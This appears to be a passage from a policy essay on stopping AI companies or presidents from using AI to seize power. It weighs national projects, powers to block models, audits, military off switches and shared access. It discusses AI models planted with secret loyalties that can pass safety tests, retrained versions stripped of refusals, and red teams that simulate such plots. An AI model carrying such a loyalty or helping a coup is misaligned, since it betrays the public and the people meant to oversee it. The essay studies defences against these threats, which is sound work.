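Careful design could reduce this danger. The project might let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. Davidson and colleagues prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation. They also want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee any such project. But someone would have to enforce these rules, because a monopoly may lose nothing if it stops sharing its models, whereas a company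 with competitors loses customers if it stops selling its best product. Forethought had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

Sharing an AI project with other countries would make it harder for one president to take over. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers that option. A partial precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. But the United States ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, once it had the bomb. An ally's veto over an AI project might not last either if the host country no longer needed the ally.

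### Where the proposal stands

As of early December 2026, the United States has not merged its AI companies into one project. The White House has compared its Genesis Mission, which uses AI for scientific research, to the Manhattan Project. But the mission relies on private companies, and several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in compute to it, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Tooze objects to the comparison in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times column. He argues that the Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, while the central figures in AI are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. Gibbons, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), also thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

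Some commentators want the government to take over AI companies anyway. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointing out that every big technological revolution has produced calls for central management in the name of safety or jobs. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, has also warned against nationalisation. He called Senator Sanders's proposal for public equity in AI companies a "stupidity tax", as Fortune reported in June.

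A government could also own some of the infrastructure and leave the companies private. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, writes that Henry Ford bid in 1921 for a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River. Congress refused, and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which expanded public control of electricity in the region. Kim reports that advocates now want the government to do more to manage compute, power and data, and that others propose golden shares with a veto when public safety is at risk. Public data centres could keep a company from cutting off its competitors, but they would also let a president cut off a company that refused his orders, unless someone he could not dismiss allocated the compute.

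### Power to block dangerous models

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by Amodei in June 2026, proposed that the US government should be able to block AI models that are too dangerous. A qualified third party would have to test models trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four risks, which are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the testers found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei compared this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

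This power would restrain companies, but a president could abuse it by blocking the models of companies that oppose him and approving those of his friends. Amodei recognises this danger and would restrict the power to the four risks. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though his essay does not explain how that protection would work. He told ABC News that the government should use the power "in a narrow way" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*).

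Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. A president who can dismiss the agency's head can influence its findings, while private testers who depend on fees from AI companies have a reason to please those companies. Quick court review of the test results would help in both cases, though judges would need technical advice from someone other than the company or the agency.

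The proposal does not directly address seizures of power. A model with a secret loyalty might pass all four tests, since it is still under somebody's control. A president's campaign to fill the courts with loyalists might not involve weapons or hacking. If the block covers only release, the company's executives could keep using a model that the public and their competitors cannot. To prevent this, the law would also have to cover internal use, or at least let outside auditors see who is using the model and for what.

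The Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the same month as Amodei's proposal, without waiting for such a law. The British government later began to assess how losing access to the best American models would harm the country (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The restriction was an export measure, not a safety ruling, but it shows that a president can already keep a company's model from many of its users. A narrow new law would protect companies only if it also limited these older powers.

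### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics say Amodei's rules would mainly help his own company. Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture normally means an industry controls its regulator. Sacks uses the term for a company that frightens politicians into passing strict rules that it can follow easily but its competitors cannot.

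His argument has a sound economic basis, because the cost of following rules doesn't grow in proportion to revenue. If testing cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which Kahn reports is running at $65 billion a year, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. A rule meant to restrain the biggest companies could leave them with fewer competitors, and competitors are one of the main protections against a company coup.

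Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker had heard this from people he trusted. Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed it. Sacks also wrote that Amodei considers AI too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". He predicted that a new agency would create a backlog of models awaiting approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

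According to Kahn, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. In the example, such an exemption would save the start-up the $20 million. But it would not help the company best placed to check the leaders, which is one just above the threshold that is trying to catch up with them.

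Amodei also argues that power in AI is concentrated because models improve with more compute, not because of regulation (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). In his view, open-weight models, which anyone can download, merely shift power to whoever has the most chips. He argues that institutions such as courts can spread power, and he supports an oversight body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal agency. Such a body would be more independent of the president than an ordinary agency, but less independent of the companies.

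Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. He writes that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, although he concedes that large chains find compliance easier. The comparison is weaker for frontier AI, which has so few companies that losing one would matter much more. Kahn mentions that lawmakers could exempt models built for national security, but thinks this would probably be a bad idea. It would be especially bad for preventing a coup, because it would exempt the models that a president could use most directly to carry one out.

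Both men have interests in the outcome. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised possible hypocrisy on both sides. Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry, and Anthropic was raising and spending billions on the technology it warned about. Their motives don't determine whether a rule is good. A testing law with a sensible exemption and quick appeals would probably restrain companies without helping the president much. Sacks's objection to a law without these features would be hard to answer.

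### Rules that apply to everyone

A model specification can restrain both a company and a government if it tells the model to refuse to help either seize power, as Anthropic's does. Davidson and colleagues want every developer's models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass the developer's security or insert a secret loyalty. They state the rule on secret loyalties separately because inserting one may not be illegal. They would also forbid government AI from serving a political party's interests.

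A model may find it hard to tell from one request that someone is planning a coup. A user who asks for the weaknesses in a ministry's computers may want to repair them or attack them, and a plan to win over legislators may be ordinary lobbying. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend keeping logs and later reviewing them alongside information about each user's job, so that reviewers can see a pattern across many conversations. But a company that could read a ministry's logs would learn the government's plans, and a president who could read everyone's logs would learn the opposition's. A legislative committee or a court would be a safer reviewer of government use than the company or the president.

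The people who train a model can also remove its rules. Companies sometimes keep versions without the usual refusals for research, and engineers often give models further training that can weaken those refusals. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies allow access to such versions only through systems that record every use, or only with several people's permission, or avoid making them at all. They are specifically concerned about the chief executive, who can usually demand exceptions. A president could demand them too, as the Pentagon did when it told Anthropic to drop its limits. A specification is therefore a weak safeguard if either the developer or its largest customer can change it alone.

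Military AI needs stricter rules. Amodei would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including by the police. He also suggests that a court or legal review panel could hold an off switch. Davidson and colleagues propose making the switch independent of the AI's own judgement, so that it could stop an AI with secret loyalties as well as one obeying an illegal order. The switch would have to be well protected, since an enemy who captured it could disarm the country.

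Davidson and colleagues also suggest that large groups of weapons should act only with several people's approval. Suppose an illegal order needs the consent of three officers out of five, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing. The order goes through about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if one officer decided alone. But if the president has chosen officers who each have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, it goes through about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one such officer alone. The rules for appointing officers therefore matter as much as the number who must approve. Davidson and colleagues also consider putting small groups of weapons under separate junior officers, which would leave more people able to refuse.

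### Audits that neither side controls

Auditors who can only question a model may miss a planted loyalty, so Davidson and colleagues want them to inspect the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and the record of who changed it. They prefer independent auditors, but if a company won't give outsiders that much access, they would have an internal team do the deeper audit and outsiders do a more limited one.

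An audit of this depth would restrain executives, but the same access could help a government plant a loyalty of its own in the model. An auditor who reported only to the president might teach the president's staff how to hide such a loyalty, or copy the weights for them. Auditors should therefore be able to inspect a model without changing it, and should report to several bodies at once. They also need to examine the versions that the army and ministries use, because an audit of the commercial model reveals little about a version that a government ordered afterwards.

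Companies can also make loyalties harder to insert. They can split development among teams so that no one controls every stage, and have several people review all the code. Davidson and colleagues want different human teams to stay in charge of different stages even after AI can do all the work. They also recommend taking a digital fingerprint of each model right after training, which is a short code computed from the model's weights. In practice, any change to the weights produces a different code. If a court, a legislature and the company each keep a copy of the fingerprint, none of them can secretly replace the model. But a fingerprint can't show that the original model was loyal to the public, and officials would need a new fingerprint after every legitimate update.

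As a last test, a company can hire a team to act as plotters and try to get an unrestricted model and plant a loyalty under realistic conditions. If the team succeeds, the company learns which defence failed before an executive or a spy finds the same gap.

### Buying from several suppliers

An army that buys AI from several suppliers limits what one disloyal company could do, but makes it more likely that at least one supplier is disloyal. If each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of having planted a loyalty in its AI, an army with one supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being entirely disloyal. With five equal suppliers, the chance that all are disloyal falls to about one in 3 million, but the chance that at least one is rises to about 23 per cent.

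A 23 per cent chance of losing a fifth of the army could be better or worse than a 5 per cent chance of losing all of it, depending on what the other four fifths would do. If they stood aside, a fifth could be enough for a coup, and having more suppliers could make one more likely. If the other machines resisted an attack on the government, having several suppliers would be a strong defence. The law would have to specify in advance when they should resist and on whose orders, and a president could try to exploit that rule by declaring his opponents the attackers.

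The suppliers must also be independent of each other, so Davidson and colleagues want different AI projects involved in both the design of the machines and the finished systems.

Buying from several companies protects much less against a president, who could order all five companies' machines to obey him and replace a supplier that refused. It works against both threats only when every contract contains the same legal limits, so that a president can't get a more obedient army by switching suppliers.

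### Access for legislatures and courts

Legislators and judges cannot check decisions they do not understand. If a president's lawyers use superhuman AI to write a justification for emergency rule, a court with only human clerks may struggle to find mistakes in it. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving as many people as possible access to AI that is good at strategy. If public release would be too dangerous, they would still give access to company employees and board members, auditors, foreign governments and representatives of all political parties.

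They would share other abilities more selectively. People who protect critical systems would be the first to get AI that is good at hacking, and others would monitor how they used it. AI for designing weapons should not spread widely, but several public bodies should supervise its use. For AI that does AI research, they emphasise sharing it with employees and auditors, since a few executives who had it to themselves could plant loyalties that nobody else could find. They strongly advise against giving any dangerous ability to only one actor. If nobody is supposed to have an ability, the safeguards that block it must be very hard to bypass, or one plotter could end up with exclusive access.

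Amodei suggests giving individuals and organisations that face legal or regulatory action a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them. This would help an opposition newspaper that a president was prosecuting selectively. It would also help AI companies, which would need it least because they could already use their own best models against regulators. A fair version would give the regulator equally good AI.

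A legislature needs access to AI that neither the executive nor any single company controls. If its AI runs through the executive's computers, the president may be able to read legislators' questions or cut off their access, and if a single company supplies the AI, that company could bias the answers. A legislature with its own secure computers and models from two or three competing companies would be much better protected. This would take more money and some technical staff, but far less of both than a national AI project.

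### What binds each side now

The laws that bind AI companies in the United States come largely from the states. Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass three that he describes as transparency legislation: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. Such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that lawmakers can see which risks need stricter rules. They could help expose a dangerous company, but they do not limit what a president does with AI once the government has it.

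Federal policy is looser. Amodei calls Trump's executive order on AI an incremental step towards a larger government role and wants Congress to go further. The White House accord is voluntary, and its announced steps require an independent auditor, who might visit only occasionally. Townhall nonetheless describes it as a commitment to embed outside evaluators in the laboratories. The news agency ANI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to accept embedded evaluators.

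Evaluators who work inside a company every day could see how it uses its most powerful models before anyone else gets them. A Townhall column proposes that they also check whether the company keeps a pledge to commit at least 75 per cent of its computing power to running models for businesses, researchers and the public. It cites an estimate that frontier developers now use less than 40 per cent to run models for actual use. The pledge would leave executives less compute for secret projects, but 25 per cent of a huge company's compute would still be a great deal. Its value also depends on whether the company can dismiss an evaluator who finds a problem.

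Companies can also limit their executives' power through their own rules. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, can appoint and remove a majority of the company's directors, who can in turn replace the chief executive, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. This is a real check on an executive whom the trustees distrust, but they would first have to find out about a plot, and they might depend on the executive's staff and AI for information.

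Older laws bind the government. Amodei mentions the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army as a police force. But the government can still buy bulk data about Americans from private companies and use it for surveillance, a gap that Amodei wants Congress to close. The government's contracts with AI companies can impose further limits, but when Anthropic insisted on two, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. In a February interview with CBS, published by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei said that having a company and the Pentagon argue over such limits was not a long-term solution.

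New laws and pledges deal mainly with what companies build, while the limits on governments predate AI. The table compares the measures by their likely effect on companies and governments.

| Measure | Effect on a company's chances of seizing power | Effect on a government's chances | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | Lower for most companies, but possibly higher for the one that supplies its AI | Much higher | Who controls the project, and who can inspect it |
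| Power to block models | Somewhat lower, unless executives keep using blocked models | Higher if the president can influence decisions | Independent testers and quick appeals |
| Specifications that forbid help with a seizure | Lower if they bind the developer | Lower if they also cover government versions | Who can retrain the model |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Lower | Lower if auditors also check government models | Whom the auditors report to |
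| Several suppliers | Lower if the other systems would resist | Little change, or higher if the president can shop around | Equal limits in every contract |
| Frontier AI for legislatures and courts | Lower | Lower | An independent supply |
| State transparency laws | Somewhat lower | Little change | Whether anyone acts on the disclosures |
| Ban on domestic autonomous weapons | Little change, unless it covers private forces | Lower | Who holds the off switch |

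The measures that lower both risks give more people information or the ability to refuse. They are slower and less dramatic than a national project, which may make them harder to pass during an emergency.

### A leader who removes the safeguards

A sufficiently powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. A chief executive can order engineers to retrain a model, and a president with a loyal legislature can repeal a law. Davidson and colleagues accept this but argue that the safeguards would still substantially reduce the risk.

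Part of their answer is that some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, and other powerful people would object if an executive took away their say in decisions about AI. The Pentagon dispute only partly supports the claim about suppliers, since the government could punish Anthropic and buy from another company.

A safeguard can also deter someone who would probably manage to remove it. Suppose a leader needs a 60 per cent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, and would have a 70 per cent chance without safeguards. If a safeguard stops one attempt in four, the chance falls to 0.75 × 70, or 52.5 per cent, and the leader does not try. A leader who fears a rival and needs only a 35 per cent chance would still go ahead. A second such safeguard would lower the chance to about 39 per cent, which is still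 high enough for this leader to try. A third would lower it to about 30 per cent and deter the attempt.

That calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a single emergency decree might suspend the audits, the approval panel and the legislature's access together. If one person can remove all three at once, they offer little more protection than one would. It would be better for a state government to control one, a court another and a competing company the third, so that a president would have to defeat each separately.

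Davidson and colleagues also expect cheap and convenient safeguards to last longer. If a review delays every project by a month, an executive who wants to abolish it can complain about productivity. If the review takes ten minutes, he needs another excuse, and others at the company may ask why he wants it gone. Davidson and colleagues recommend starting this work early, so that the safeguards are in place when AI first becomes capable of helping with a coup.
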